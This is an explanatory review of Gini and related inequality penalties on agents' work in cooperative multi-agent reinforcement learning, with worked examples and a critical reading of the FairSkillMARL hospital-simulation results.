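# Fairness terms in the rewards of multi-agent learning: Gini penalties on agents' contributions, the choice of weight, and the cost to team performance

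## What a team reward leaves out, and how uneven work is measured

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to increase a reward. Many applications involve teams, such as self-driving vehicles on one road network, a city's traffic signals or a factory's machines. Designers often give every member of a team the same reward, based on what the team achieves together.

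A shared reward does not specify how the agents should divide the work. A team in which one agent does nearly everything can earn as much as one that spreads the work evenly, and training on the reward alone need not favour either. One remedy is to add a fairness term. The designer measures how unevenly the agents have worked, multiplies the result by a weight and subtracts it from the team reward. The designer must choose what the agents should have equal amounts of and how to measure inequality. The term also gives the team a second goal, which may conflict with maximising the team reward.

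### One reward for the whole team

The standard model runs in discrete time steps. At each step the environment is in some state. Each of the n agents observes part of that state and picks an action, and the n actions together form the joint action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the joint action, and issues a reward. In the cooperative problem that Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, study, every agent receives this same number, the team reward. A policy maps what an agent has observed so far to a probability for each action open to it. The agents learn to maximize the expected return,

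R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

If three robots share a team reward of 1 per box and deliver all twelve of their boxes before time runs out, the return is 12 when γ equals 1, however they divide the work. Each robot could deliver four boxes, they could deliver six, four and two, or one could deliver all twelve while the others stand still. Reward functions in the literature often have this form. For example, *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare* (Ekpo, La and colleagues, 2025) uses a hospital simulation in which the reward at each step is the rise in a progress score. The undiscounted rewards therefore add up to the final score minus the starting score, regardless of which agent provided the treatment.

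Time pressure partly changes this. With a deadline or heavy discounting, a team that works in parallel earns more than one that leaves everything to a single member. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, relied on this effect when they trained teams of language-model agents, each with a chief executive and up to eight specialists, on one collective reward. They capped the time for each task because, without a cap, sequential and parallel work with the same result would earn the same reward.

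The cap rewards speed, however, and the division of work that emerged was far from even. During training, lead engineers rose from about 1% to 11% of the agents hired for software-building tasks. A lead made twice as many production tool calls (those that do the building) as the other specialists, and used 6.5% of its calls for coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. Average scores on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% during the same run, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of concentrated work on those scores.

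Concentration can also arise by accident during learning. Suppose that two agents learn soccer with goals as the team reward, and one becomes the better scorer first. The weaker player's shots produce worse results on average, so it learns to avoid shooting and does not improve. Sunehag and colleagues call this the "lazy agent" problem. In one of their simple experiments, a central learner that controlled two agents learned an inefficient policy in which only one of them was active. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, also observe that a team can solve its task while some members contribute nothing. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes lazy agents as a persistent difficulty in teams of language models too.

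### Why the division of work matters

An idle agent is a problem when the agents stand for people, though an idle robot may not be if only output counts. Ekpo and colleagues give burnout as their motive. If the best-qualified worker in an emergency department takes all the complex tasks, that worker becomes fatigued, however well the team performs. Machines also wear out, and *Multi-objective Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2017) is motivated by a battery controller that must meet unpredictable demand for power while keeping the degradation of its cells balanced.

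Early advantages may also compound. Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a small game to study this "Matthew effect" (the rich get richer). Ten agents modelled on Pac-Man start with different positions, sizes and speeds, and earn a reward of 1 for each ghost they eat. Each ghost makes the eater larger and faster, up to a limit, which makes the next one easier to catch. When each agent learned to maximize its own reward, the least successful ate 1 ghost and the most successful about 202, averaged over five training runs. When all ten learned to maximize their average reward, the extremes were 2 and 126, but relative inequality (the coefficient of variation, defined below) was unchanged at 0.86, and the total number of ghosts eaten fell from 791 to 527.

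A fixed role can have the same effect as a head start. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider games in which one agent moves first and the others respond. In the simplest, two players want to go out together, but one prefers a film and the other a ballet. The leader gets its preferred evening and a payoff of 2, while the follower gets 1. Over ten rounds the two players collect 30 in total whoever leads, but a permanent leader gets 20 of that and its follower 10, while players who take turns leading get 15 each.

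### What the agents should have equal amounts of

Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, noted that researchers on computer networks took fairness to mean equal allocation but could not agree on what to allocate equally. Some wanted equal delay for all users, and others wanted equal throughput. Research on learning agents is similarly divided between equality of rewards received, of work done and of marginal contribution.

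*Rewards received* are the usual measure when each agent has its own reward. Jiang and Lu compare the agents' average rewards up to the current step. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports the Gini index of the agents' utilities alongside the total number of apples they eat, which it uses as a measure of efficiency. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) treats fairness as a matter of how returns are distributed, not how large they are in total. Rewards received can't reveal uneven work under a pure team reward, because all agents receive the same reward however the work is divided.

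*Work done* is the natural thing to measure in a team with a common reward. Ekpo and colleagues count the sub-tasks that each agent completes, and *AdaFair-MARL* (2025) keeps a running count of each agent's validated task completions. A designer can also record time, energy or distance, and the choice affects which agent appears to have done more. A robot that takes two boxes to the far end of a warehouse may travel further than one that delivers six nearby. An even workload also does not prove that the agents learned to share. In a foraging simulation, *Beyond Task Performance* (2026) found fairly balanced workloads among agents that followed a greedy rule and ignored their teammates. A single collector could not exploit all the discovered resources alone, so the others inevitably got some.

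An agent's *marginal contribution* is what the team would lose without it. Sunehag and colleagues describe a related device, the difference reward, which measures the effect of one agent's action on the reward of the whole system. It makes learning easier but can be impractical because it requires knowledge about the state of the system. Marginal contribution can differ sharply from work done. Suppose that any two of the three robots could deliver all twelve boxes in time. Removing any one robot would not reduce the number of boxes delivered, so all three marginal contributions are zero, although the robots delivered six, four and two. If instead only the third robot can open the warehouse door, its marginal contribution is all twelve boxes, although it carried two.

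The three readings give different results in Cleanup, a widely used test environment. Agents earn reward only by collecting apples, and apples regrow only if somebody cleans up waste. Kim and Sycara point out that training on the collective return encourages some agents to clean all the time. Such an agent collects no apples, does heavy work and is close to indispensable. Equalizing apples would require letting it collect some, but the work would stay uneven unless the others also cleaned.

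In fairness terms for team rewards, "contribution" usually means the number of sub-tasks an agent has completed. This count is easy to record, but it treats all sub-tasks as equally hard and all agents as equally able. Jain and colleagues correct for unequal claims by dividing what each party gets by what it is entitled to and comparing the ratios. Applying this correction to work would halve the count of a robot twice as fast as its two teammates, so a division of six boxes for the faster robot and three for each of the others would register as equal.

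### Three measures of inequality

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the amounts of work done by n agents. The Gini coefficient, which comes from the study of income inequality, is

G = (sum of the gaps |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs of agents) / (n · (x₁ + … + xₙ)).

For robots that deliver 6, 4 and 2 boxes, the gaps are 2, 4 and 2, which add up to 8. The denominator is 3 × 12 = 36, so G = 8/36 = 0.222. Some authors, including Ekpo and colleagues, count every pair twice and divide by 2n² times the mean, which gives the same number.

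The Gini coefficient comes from the Lorenz curve, which plots the cumulative share of the work against the cumulative share of the robots, ordered from least to most busy. The curve starts at zero. The least busy third of the team delivered 2 of the 12 boxes, so the curve reaches one sixth there. The least busy two thirds delivered 6, so it then reaches one half, and it ends at one for the whole team. If every robot had delivered the same number, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The more unequal the shares, the further it sags below that diagonal. The coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. Here that area is 1/9, so the coefficient is again 0.222.

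Jain's index, which Jain and colleagues proposed for shared computer systems, measures equality instead, so higher values are better:

J = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n · (x₁² + … + xₙ²)).

For the robots, J = 12² / (3 × (36 + 16 + 4)) = 144/168 = 0.857. When some people receive equal amounts and the rest get nothing, J is the share of people who received anything. For example, if 10 people out of 100 get 2 dollars each and the others get nothing, J is 0.10.

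The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The robots' mean is 4 and their deviations from it are 2, 0 and −2. The average squared deviation is 8/3, its square root is 1.633, and 1.633/4 = 0.408. Jain's index is J = 1/(1 + CV²), so each measure can be computed from the other, and both rank divisions from most to least even in the same order.

Published values of the CV need some care because the formula varies. Jiang and Lu divide the squared deviations by n − 1 instead of n, which raises a CV of 0.408 to 0.5. Jain and colleagues wrongly give the CV as variance over mean in a list of measures early in their report, but define it correctly later.

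| Boxes per robot | Total | Gini | Jain | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5, 4, 3 | 12 | 0.111 | 0.960 | 0.204 |
| 6, 4, 2 | 12 | 0.222 | 0.857 | 0.408 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 0.222 | 0.857 | 0.408 |
| 7, 4, 2 | 13 | 0.256 | 0.816 | 0.474 |
| 7, 5, 3 | 15 | 0.178 | 0.904 | 0.327 |
| 12, 0, 0 | 12 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.414 |

The Gini coefficient does not always rank divisions of work in the same order as the other two measures. With three agents, the gaps between pairs of agents add up to twice the gap between the busiest and the least busy, so for a given total the coefficient depends only on that largest gap. Divisions of 12, 8, 4 and 13, 6, 5 both have a Gini coefficient of 0.222, but Jain's index is 0.857 for the first and 0.835 for the second.

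### How the measures behave

All three measures are independent of scale. Robots that deliver 3, 2 and 1 boxes get the same values as robots that deliver 6, 4 and 2. This allows comparisons between long and short episodes, but it also means that every robot can halve its output without changing the team's measured fairness. Adding one box to each robot's count, which turns 6, 4 and 2 into 7, 5 and 3, lowers inequality on every measure.

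Extra work by one agent can make either measure better or worse. Jain and colleagues proved that a small increase in one party's amount raises the index only if that amount is below the sum of the squares of all the amounts divided by their sum. For 6, 4 and 2 boxes, this threshold is 56/12, or about 4.7. A fifth box for the middle robot therefore raises the index to 0.867, while a seventh box for the busiest robot lowers it to 0.816. The Gini coefficient, for which lower values are better, also improves in the first case, from 0.222 to 0.205, and worsens in the second, to 0.256. A penalty based on either measure therefore makes useful work by the busiest agent less attractive, even when no other agent is free to do it.

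The measures also do not account for which agent did how much. Contributions of 6, 4, 2 and 2, 4, 6 have the same Gini coefficient, whether the agent with six sub-tasks is a specialist or a trainee. Some fairness requirements use measures that take the affected agent's identity into account. Identity also matters when work is measured over several episodes. If three robots deliver 6, 4 and 2 boxes in one episode and 2, 4 and 6 in the next, the Gini coefficient is 0.222 in each episode, but 0 over both because each robot has delivered eight boxes.

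The limits of these measures depend on the size of the team. When one of n agents does everything, the Gini coefficient reaches its maximum, (n − 1)/n, which is 0.5 for two agents, 0.667 for three and 0.9 for ten. Jain's index then falls to its minimum, 1/n, and the CV rises to its maximum, √(n − 1). A Jain's index of 0.5 is therefore the worst possible result for a pair, but in a team of ten it could mean that five agents share all the work equally. *The Optimization Trilemma* (2026) correctly gives the lower limit of the index as 1/n, whereas *AdaFair-MARL* gives it as 0.

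Jain and colleagues showed that if the busiest agent does at most K times as much as the least busy, the index is at least 4K/(K + 1)². For the robots that deliver six and two boxes, K = 3 and the bound is 0.75.

The formulas assume that no amount is negative. Counts of sub-tasks never are, but rewards can be, for example when agents receive a small penalty at every step. Three agents with rewards of 3, 0 and −1 have a Gini coefficient of 8/6, or about 1.33, well above the maximum for non-negative amounts.

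At the start of an episode no agent has done any work, so all three formulas divide zero by zero and the program has to assign a value. If it assigns perfect equality, an idle team counts as perfectly fair. The first completed sub-task then changes the counts to 1, 0, 0, and the Gini coefficient of a three-agent team jumps to its maximum of 0.667. It drops to 0.333 at 1, 1, 0 and to 0 at 1, 1, 1. These swings occur even when the team shares work as evenly as it can, which matters if the agents receive the penalty during the episode.

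### Two objectives instead of one

Once fairness counts, the team has two objectives, and it may not be clear which of two policies is better. The usual way to compare them is dominance, which Busa-Fekete and colleagues set out for problems of this kind. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no available outcome dominates. On the front, any improvement in one objective makes another worse.

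Suppose that the three robots could learn any of four policies:

| Policy | Boxes per robot | Total | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 4, 2 | 12 | 0.222 |
| B | 4, 3, 3 | 10 | 0.067 |
| C | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 0 |
| D | 5, 3, 1 | 9 | 0.296 |

Policy D is off the front because A delivers more boxes and divides them more evenly. A, B and C are all on the front, and its definition doesn't determine which of them to choose. That choice depends on how many boxes one is willing to give up for a more even division.

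An ordinary learning algorithm needs a single number to maximize. Scalarization supplies one by combining the objectives, most simply as

total − λ · Gini,

where λ is the penalty weight. With λ = 5 the scores of A, B and C are 10.9, 9.7 and 9.0, so the algorithm should settle on A. With λ = 14 they are 8.9, 9.1 and 9.0, and B is best. With λ = 20, C is. Any weight below about 12.9 leaves the choice at A, as if there were no penalty at all. These thresholds belong to a reward of 1 per box. If each box earned 100, they would be a hundred times higher.

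In this approach, the designer measures fairness separately and then combines it with the total. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) distinguishes this from using a single function of the agents' utilities that already favours the worse off, such as the generalized Gini welfare function. The difference matters because an inequality index does not measure how much there is to share. *How to measure efficiency?* (2007) points out that giving one party more can lower Jain's index, so the allocation with the best index may not be on the Pareto front.

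If the robots' numbers are rewards received, changing the division from 6, 4, 2 to 2, 2, 2 makes two agents worse off and nobody better off, yet 2, 2, 2 gets a perfect score for evenness on all three measures. Subtracting a Gini penalty from the total reward prevents such a choice only if the penalty's weight, λ, is moderate. If these were the only two options, 2, 2, 2 would score higher for any λ above 27.

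## A Gini penalty on sub-task contributions

A Gini penalty on contributions enters training through the reward. The program counts the sub-tasks that each agent has completed, computes the Gini coefficient G of the counts and gives every agent the reward

r = R − λG

where R is the team reward and λ is the penalty weight.

The penalty makes the value of a sub-task depend on who completes it. Suppose that the three robots have delivered 6, 4 and 2 boxes, that each box earns 1, and that λ = 5. If the busiest robot delivers another box, the Gini coefficient rises and the team's score goes up by 0.83. If the least busy robot delivers it, the coefficient falls to 0.154 and the score goes up by 1.34, so the team does better to leave the box to that robot.

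This preference weakens as the robots do more work. At 60, 40 and 20 boxes, one more box adds 0.98 to the reward if it comes from the busiest robot and 1.04 if it comes from the least busy. The total keeps growing, but the Gini coefficient cannot exceed 0.667 in a team of three, so a weight that affects behaviour in a short task may hardly matter in a long one.

At the start of training the problem is the reverse, because a heavy penalty can discourage the early successes from which agents learn the task. Untrained agents complete few sub-tasks, and one agent usually completes the first. A team that delivers only one box scores 1 − 5 × 0.667 = −2.33, while an idle team scores 0 if the program treats its undefined Gini coefficient as perfect equality. One robot working alone would have to deliver four boxes for its team to outscore an idle one. Two robots with one box each would score 0.33.

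### The FairSkillMARL reward

Ekpo and colleagues used a penalty of this kind in FairSkillMARL, a reward for simulated hospital teams that they published in August 2025. Hospital staff differ in skill, so the penalty has a second part, which grows when sub-tasks go to less skilled agents. The full reward is

r = R − λ[αL₁ + (1 − α)L₂]

Here R is the rise in the team's progress score, and L₁ is the Gini coefficient of the agents' sub-task counts. L₂ measures what Ekpo and colleagues call skill-task misalignment. It compares the skill that the team applied with the skill it could have applied:

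L₂ = 1 − (total skill of the agents that did the sub-tasks) / (total skill if the most skilled agent had done each one)

L₂ is 0 when the most skilled agent does every sub-task. The weight α sets the balance between the two parts of the penalty, from only skill at α = 0 to only the Gini coefficient at α = 1.

In the specialized team described in the paper's appendix, one agent has level 3 in chest compressions, another has level 2 in rescue breaths, and the third has level 2 in giving shocks with a defibrillator. All their other skills are at level 1. Suppose a patient needs three compressions, two breaths and one shock, each counting as one sub-task. If each sub-task is done by the agent most skilled at it, the skill levels add up to 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 2 = 15.

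| Who does the six sub-tasks | Counts | L₁ | L₂ | Combined, α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each specialist does its own | 3, 2, 1 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.156 |
| The shock specialist takes over one compression | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0.133 | 0.040 |
| The compression specialist does everything | 6, 0, 0 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.527 |

When the shock specialist takes over a compression, an agent with skill level 1 replaces one with level 3. The applied skill falls from 15 to 13, so L₂ is 1 − 13/15, or 0.133. At α = 0.7, this even division has the lowest penalty of the three. For any α below 0.375, the division in which each specialist does only their own work has the lowest penalty.

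L₂ alone does not prevent overwork. If one agent is the best at everything, L₂ is 0 when that agent does all the work, and only the Gini term penalizes this division. If all agents are equally skilled, L₂ is 0 however they divide the work, so at α = 0 the whole penalty is 0 for any value of λ.

Whether L₂ measures fairness is debatable. Ekpo and colleagues argue that workers take longer and make more mistakes on tasks outside their expertise, so equal task counts can hide unequal burdens. However, *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (2025) uses almost the same quantity, the average capability of whoever completed each task, to measure efficiency. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark in which language models distribute tasks among other agents, also treats sending work to capable agents as efficient and measures fairness separately. The formula fits this second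 view better, because L₂ adds up skill over the whole team and does not depend on how the burden falls on any one worker.

The formula also leaves it unclear how often the penalty is subtracted. Ekpo and colleagues count sub-tasks over an episode but subtract the penalty from the reward for a single step. With λ = 1, a combined penalty of 0.3 lowers the team's total reward by 0.3 if the program subtracts it once, but by 15 if it subtracts it at every step of a 50-step episode. Anyone reusing a published value of λ needs to know which the program does.

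### The hospital simulation

Ekpo and colleagues tested the reward in MARLHospital, a simulation they built on a cooking game for AI agents. Three agents representing healthcare workers move between a patient's bed, a table and several hospital carts. In the chest-compression task, they must fetch a board, place it under the patient and give a set number of compressions (three in the sample configuration). The rescue-breath task adds a pump, which they must fetch and place on the patient before giving breaths. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, and the success rate is the share of test episodes in which the team reaches its goal.

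The simulation has three kinds of team. In a uniform team, all agents can do everything equally well. In a specialized team, each agent is better at one sub-task but can still do the others. In an interdependent team, each agent lacks at least two of the skills, so the agents have to cooperate.

Designers can also switch on an energy limit. Each compression then uses some of an agent's energy, which it recovers by resting, so agents have to take turns. Real resuscitation teams change who gives compressions every two minutes for the same reason.

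Ekpo and colleagues first trained four standard algorithms on the team reward alone, with four training runs (seeds) each. Without the energy limit, the value-decomposition method of Sunehag and colleagues (VDN) performed best. After two million training steps, it succeeded in 85% of chest-compression episodes with uniform teams, 79% with specialized teams and 70% with interdependent ones. On rescue breaths, the figures were 80%, 74% and 61%.

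Another algorithm, MAPPO, succeeded in only 2% of compression episodes with specialized teams, despite ten times as much training. With the energy limit on, its success rate was 97%. Ekpo and colleagues suggest that compulsory turn-taking may have made it easier to learn which actions helped. The simulation's rules imposed the turns, so agents that must learn to share from a penalty may not benefit in the same way.

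The same algorithms also differed in how evenly their agents worked when the reward contained no fairness term. Without the energy limit, VDN had the highest success rates but divided the work very unevenly, while MAPPO produced balanced teams that almost always failed.

The agents have little information to help them even out their work. Each observes 58 yes-or-no features covering the patient's condition, the agents' positions and skills, the items they hold and the actions available. None of these features records how many sub-tasks each agent has completed, which is what the penalty depends on. The agents' neural networks have a memory, so an agent could in principle keep track of its own work, but its observations don't show which teammate has done least.

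### What happened to the division of work

For the fairness experiments, Ekpo and colleagues trained teams for one million steps, again with four seeds. They compared penalties with α = 0 and α = 0.7 against the Fair-Efficient Network (FEN) of Jiang and Lu, which they describe as penalizing agents that deviate from the team's average resource use. The results for specialized teams were as follows.

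| λ | Method | Success rate | Gini | Share of work per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | α = 0 | 11% ± 10 | 0.27 | 33%, 37%, 30% |
| 0 | α = 0.7 | 10% ± 6 | 0.32 | 40%, 40%, 21% |
| 0 | FEN | 9% ± 5 | 0.30 | 28%, 38%, 33% |
| 1 | α = 0 | 10% ± 7 | 0.34 | 44%, 40%, 15% |
| 1 | α = 0.7 | 7% ± 4 | 0.40 | 50%, 35%, 15% |
| 1 | FEN | 16% ± 18 | 0.35 | 41%, 37%, 22% |
| 4 | α = 0 | 8% ± 7 | 0.37 | 46%, 33%, 21% |
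| 4 | α = 0.7 | 11% ± 8 | 0.35 | 37%, 49%, 18% |
| 4 | FEN | 43% ± 44 | 0.25 | 31%, 42%, 27% |

The first two rows show roughly how much these numbers vary by chance. When λ is 0, the penalty is 0, so α makes no difference and both sets of teams trained on the same reward. Yet their Gini coefficients differ by 0.05, and the third agent's share of the work is 30% in one set and 21% in the other. Differences of this size elsewhere in the table may also be due to chance.

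Ekpo and colleagues label the α = 0 rows "workload", as if those teams were penalized only for uneven work, but the label is probably a mistake. Setting α to 0 in their formula removes the Gini term and leaves only the skill term, and they also write that α = 1 considers only workload and that α = 0 puts skill first. In the α = 0 rows, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and then 0.37 as the penalty grew. If the label is wrong, this rise does not count against Gini penalties, because a penalty for using less skilled agents gives no reason to share work evenly and may push work towards specialists.

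The rows with α = 0.7 include the Gini term but show no benefit in specialized teams. The Gini coefficient was 0.32 without a penalty, 0.40 at λ = 1 and 0.35 at λ = 4.

FEN at λ = 4 had the highest success rate and the lowest Gini coefficient in the table. Ekpo and colleagues conclude that a simpler fairness term may give more stable coordination when the penalty is strong. *Idea*, a 2025 conference abstract about fairness in settings such as healthcare, similarly reports that strong penalties favour simpler algorithms unless properly tuned. But a success rate of 43% ± 44 is weak support for a claim about stability, because two runs that succeeded 86% of the time and two that never succeeded would produce almost the same figures.

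Uniform teams offer a cleaner test of the Gini penalty, although Ekpo and colleagues do not present them as one. In these teams L₂ is always 0, so if the runs followed the published formula, those with α = 0 had no effective penalty and those with α = 0.7 had a pure Gini penalty with a weight of 0.7. With λ = 1, the Gini coefficient was 0.40 at α = 0 and 0.34 at α = 0.7, and the success rates were 12% ± 6 and 25% ± 18. Both differences favour the penalty, but the gap in the Gini coefficient is only slightly larger than the one that arose by chance at λ = 0, and the ranges of the success rates overlap widely.

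FEN reached a success rate of 19% in uniform teams and a Gini coefficient of 0.34, but one of its agents did only 4% of the work. The main table gives the spread of its success rate as 0.00, while the appendix gives it as "nan" ("not a number"), which software commonly returns for the standard deviation of a single value. The result therefore probably comes from one run instead of four.

### Varying the Gini term's share of the penalty

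In another experiment, on the rescue-breath task, Ekpo and colleagues kept λ at 1 and varied α. The range in the table below is the largest share of the work minus the smallest, in percentage points.

| Method | Success rate | Gini | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (skill only) | 6% ± 4 | 0.42 | 28.9 |
| α = 0.5 | 9% ± 2 | 0.39 | 26.8 |
| α = 0.7 | 13% ± 6 | 0.33 | 24.7 |
| α = 1 (Gini only) | 5% ± 2 | 0.32 | 33.4 |
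| FEN | 15% ± 10 | 0.34 | 26.3 |

Here the Gini coefficient falls steadily from 0.42 to 0.32 as the Gini term's share of the penalty grows. This is the paper's best evidence that the term works as intended. It also supports the formula over the "workload" label. If the α = 0 runs had used a pure Gini penalty, they would have been the same experiment as the α = 1 runs, yet the two had the highest and lowest Gini coefficients of the five.

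The teams that divided the work most evenly also had the lowest success rate, 5%. At that rate, it is hard to judge the value of an even division, since the agents may be doing equal amounts of work that doesn't help the patient. No method in this experiment succeeded in more than 15% of episodes, while VDN had succeeded in between 61% and 80% on the same task with twice the training and no fairness term. The fairness tables do not list the learning algorithm, so the penalty, the shorter training and a weaker algorithm could each explain the gap.

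The α = 1 row seems inconsistent, since it has both the lowest Gini coefficient and the widest range. In a team of three, the coefficient equals two thirds of the range when both describe the same division of work. A range of 33.4 points would give 0.22, but the table has 0.32. The mismatch is larger for the α = 0 teams trained with λ = 0, whose average shares of 33%, 37% and 30% would give 0.04, while the reported coefficient is 0.27.

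Averaging can explain this, since uneven shares even out when different agents do most of the work in different episodes or training runs. The Gini coefficients in these tables are therefore better than the shares for judging how teams worked within an episode. The shares are relevant to whether the same agent does most of the work every time.

The experimental results also conflict on which α is better. With λ = 1 in specialized teams, α = 0.7 did worse than α = 0, with a success rate of 7% against 10% and a Gini coefficient of 0.40 against 0.34. When Ekpo and colleagues varied α, however, α = 0.7 did better than α = 0 under the same conditions, with a success rate of 13% against 6% and a Gini coefficient of 0.33 against 0.42.

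The paper's conclusion cites only the favourable comparison of success rates (p = 0.02) and calls it an improvement over pure workload balancing. But in the paper's formula, the baseline, α = 0, is pure skill alignment. If the formula is right, the comparison shows that a skill penalty works better with a Gini term added, which is close to the opposite of what the paper set out to demonstrate.

None of the tables reports L₂, so they can't show whether the skill term led agents to take on sub-tasks that suited them, or whether teams that balanced their workload assigned sub-tasks to the wrong agents. The abstract suggests that fairness based only on equal workload might lead to such mismatches.

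### Errors in the published figures

Several of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The text gives a range of 31.45 points for the uniform teams with α = 0.7, but the table gives 9.89, which agrees with the shares listed beside it. In its discussion of the best α, the text cites a figure of 36.7% that is not in the corresponding table, where the success rate is 13%. The text also describes the success rate at α = 1 as only marginally lower, although it is 5%, less than half of 13%. The three agents' shares for α = 0.7 and λ = 4 add up to 104%.

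These errors are in the September 2025 version, which came a month after the paper first appeared. Most of them would not change the overall findings, which are already uncertain because each setting had four runs. The labelling of α is more serious because it determines what the main comparison tested. Anyone building on the results would need to check the code or the original logs to find out which penalty the "workload" teams received.

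The paper defines a Gini penalty on sub-task counts precisely enough for others to implement, apart from its timing, and provides an environment for testing it. Its experiments do not establish that the penalty makes teams fairer or settle how it affects success rates.

### Where the idea came from

Ekpo and colleagues describe their Gini baseline as a measure of agents' contributions to sub-tasks within the reward function and credit it to Busa-Fekete and colleagues. The method in that 2017 paper shares little with the baseline beyond the name Gini and an interest in balance. In it, a single learner minimizes a weighted sum of several costs, with the most weight on the largest cost. The paper contains no team of agents, no count of sub-tasks and no penalty subtracted from a team reward.

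The penalty's components predate FairSkillMARL. *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams* (2022) defined a fair allocation as one that gives every teammate the same number of sub-tasks, and considered equal travel distance as an alternative. Its robots solve an optimization problem to choose an allocation that is both fair and easy for a human partner to understand. Its definition of fairness is close to that of a Gini penalty, but the method does not use the Gini coefficient.

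Researchers in multi-agent learning were meanwhile applying the Gini coefficient to rewards and wealth. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022) measured equality in Cleanup, the game of apples and waste, as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of agents' rewards. Rewards were more equal when six agents were split into two teams of three, or three teams of two, than when each agent learned for itself. When all six formed one team with a shared reward, equality was 1 by definition, however they divided the work. *TaxAI* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) simulated a government that sets taxes for up to 10,000 households. One of its possible goals is social equity, which here concerns inequality in the households' wealth.

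By 2024, researchers had added fairness terms based on agents' work to the reward, using measures other than the Gini coefficient. In *Cooperation and fairness in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Aloor, Nayak and colleagues trained agents to navigate efficiently and fairly, with a reward based on how evenly the agents shared the distance travelled. They measured evenness with the coefficient of variation.

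In May 2025, *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* used a reward of 1 minus an unfairness score, given to the algorithm once all the tasks were complete. An invalid action received a penalty of 1, and every other step received a reward of 0. This reward replaced the efficiency reward entirely, so it needed no weight between fairness and efficiency, unlike a combined reward such as FairSkillMARL's.

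FairSkillMARL, from August 2025, appears to be the first published method to subtract a Gini coefficient of agents' sub-task counts from a team reward. It cites a 2017 paper, but on present evidence the penalty did not originate there. An earlier example may well exist, because the step is simple and the coefficient is common in fairness research.

Other researchers have since applied inequality measures to the same kind of count. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, from October 2025, computes the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each agent has received. It then multiplies 1 minus that coefficient by the return on investment, a measure of how productively the language model in charge has assigned the work. The penalty for inequality is therefore proportional to output, so a Gini coefficient of 0.222 lowers any score by 22.2%. The benchmark uses this product to rank language models,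 not to train them. *Beyond Task Performance* also computes the Gini coefficient of workloads only to evaluate its foraging teams, while *AdaFair-MARL* requires a minimum level of Jain's index during training.

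## Building fairness into the objective instead of subtracting a penalty

A Gini penalty, like the one in FairSkillMARL, keeps the team reward and subtracts a measure of inequality from it. The alternative is to replace the team reward with what economists call a social welfare function, a single function of the agents' individual outcomes, here giving most weight to the worst off. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2021) requires three properties of a fair one. Its value must stay the same if two agents swap outcomes, rise if a better-off agent gives up part of its lead to a worse-off one, and rise if one agent gains and nobody loses. A team reward with a Gini penalty has the first two properties, but lacks the third if the penalty's weight is large enough.

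### The generalized Gini welfare function

The generalized Gini welfare function has all three. To compute it, sort the n outcomes from smallest to largest, so that x₍₁₎ belongs to the worst-off agent and x₍ₙ₎ to the best-off. Then multiply each by a weight and add up:

W = w₁x₍₁₎ + w₂x₍₂₎ + … + wₙx₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0

Zimmer and colleagues use weights that halve at each rank, starting with 1/2 for the agent that contributes least, then 1/4, then 1/8. For robots that deliver 6, 4 and 2 boxes, W is 2/2 + 4/4 + 6/8 = 2.75. If each robot delivers four, W is 3.5. The weights belong to ranks, not to agents, so if the robot with two boxes overtakes another, the largest weight passes to whichever robot is now last.

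The designer still has to choose how steeply the weights fall from the worst-off agent to the best-off. Equal weights give the plain total, and putting all the weight on the worst-off agent gives the maximin rule. Between these extremes, the choice can matter a great deal. With ten agents, if each weight is half the previous one, the worst-off agent counts 512 times as much as the best-off.

One set of weights links the function to the ordinary Gini coefficient. If

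wᵢ = (2(n − i) + 1)/n²

then W equals the mean outcome times (1 − G). For three agents, the weights are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. With outcomes of 2, 4 and 6, W is (10 + 12 + 6)/9 = 28/9, and the mean times (1 − G) is 4 × (1 − 2/9), which is also 28/9.

The proof starts from the sum of the gaps between all pairs of outcomes. The outcome at rank i is the larger one in i − 1 pairs and the smaller one in n − i pairs, so its coefficient in the sum is 2i − n − 1. Dividing the sum by n² gives the mean times G. In the mean, every outcome has a coefficient of n/n². Subtracting the mean times G from the mean leaves a coefficient of (n − 2i + n + 1)/n², which is the weight above.

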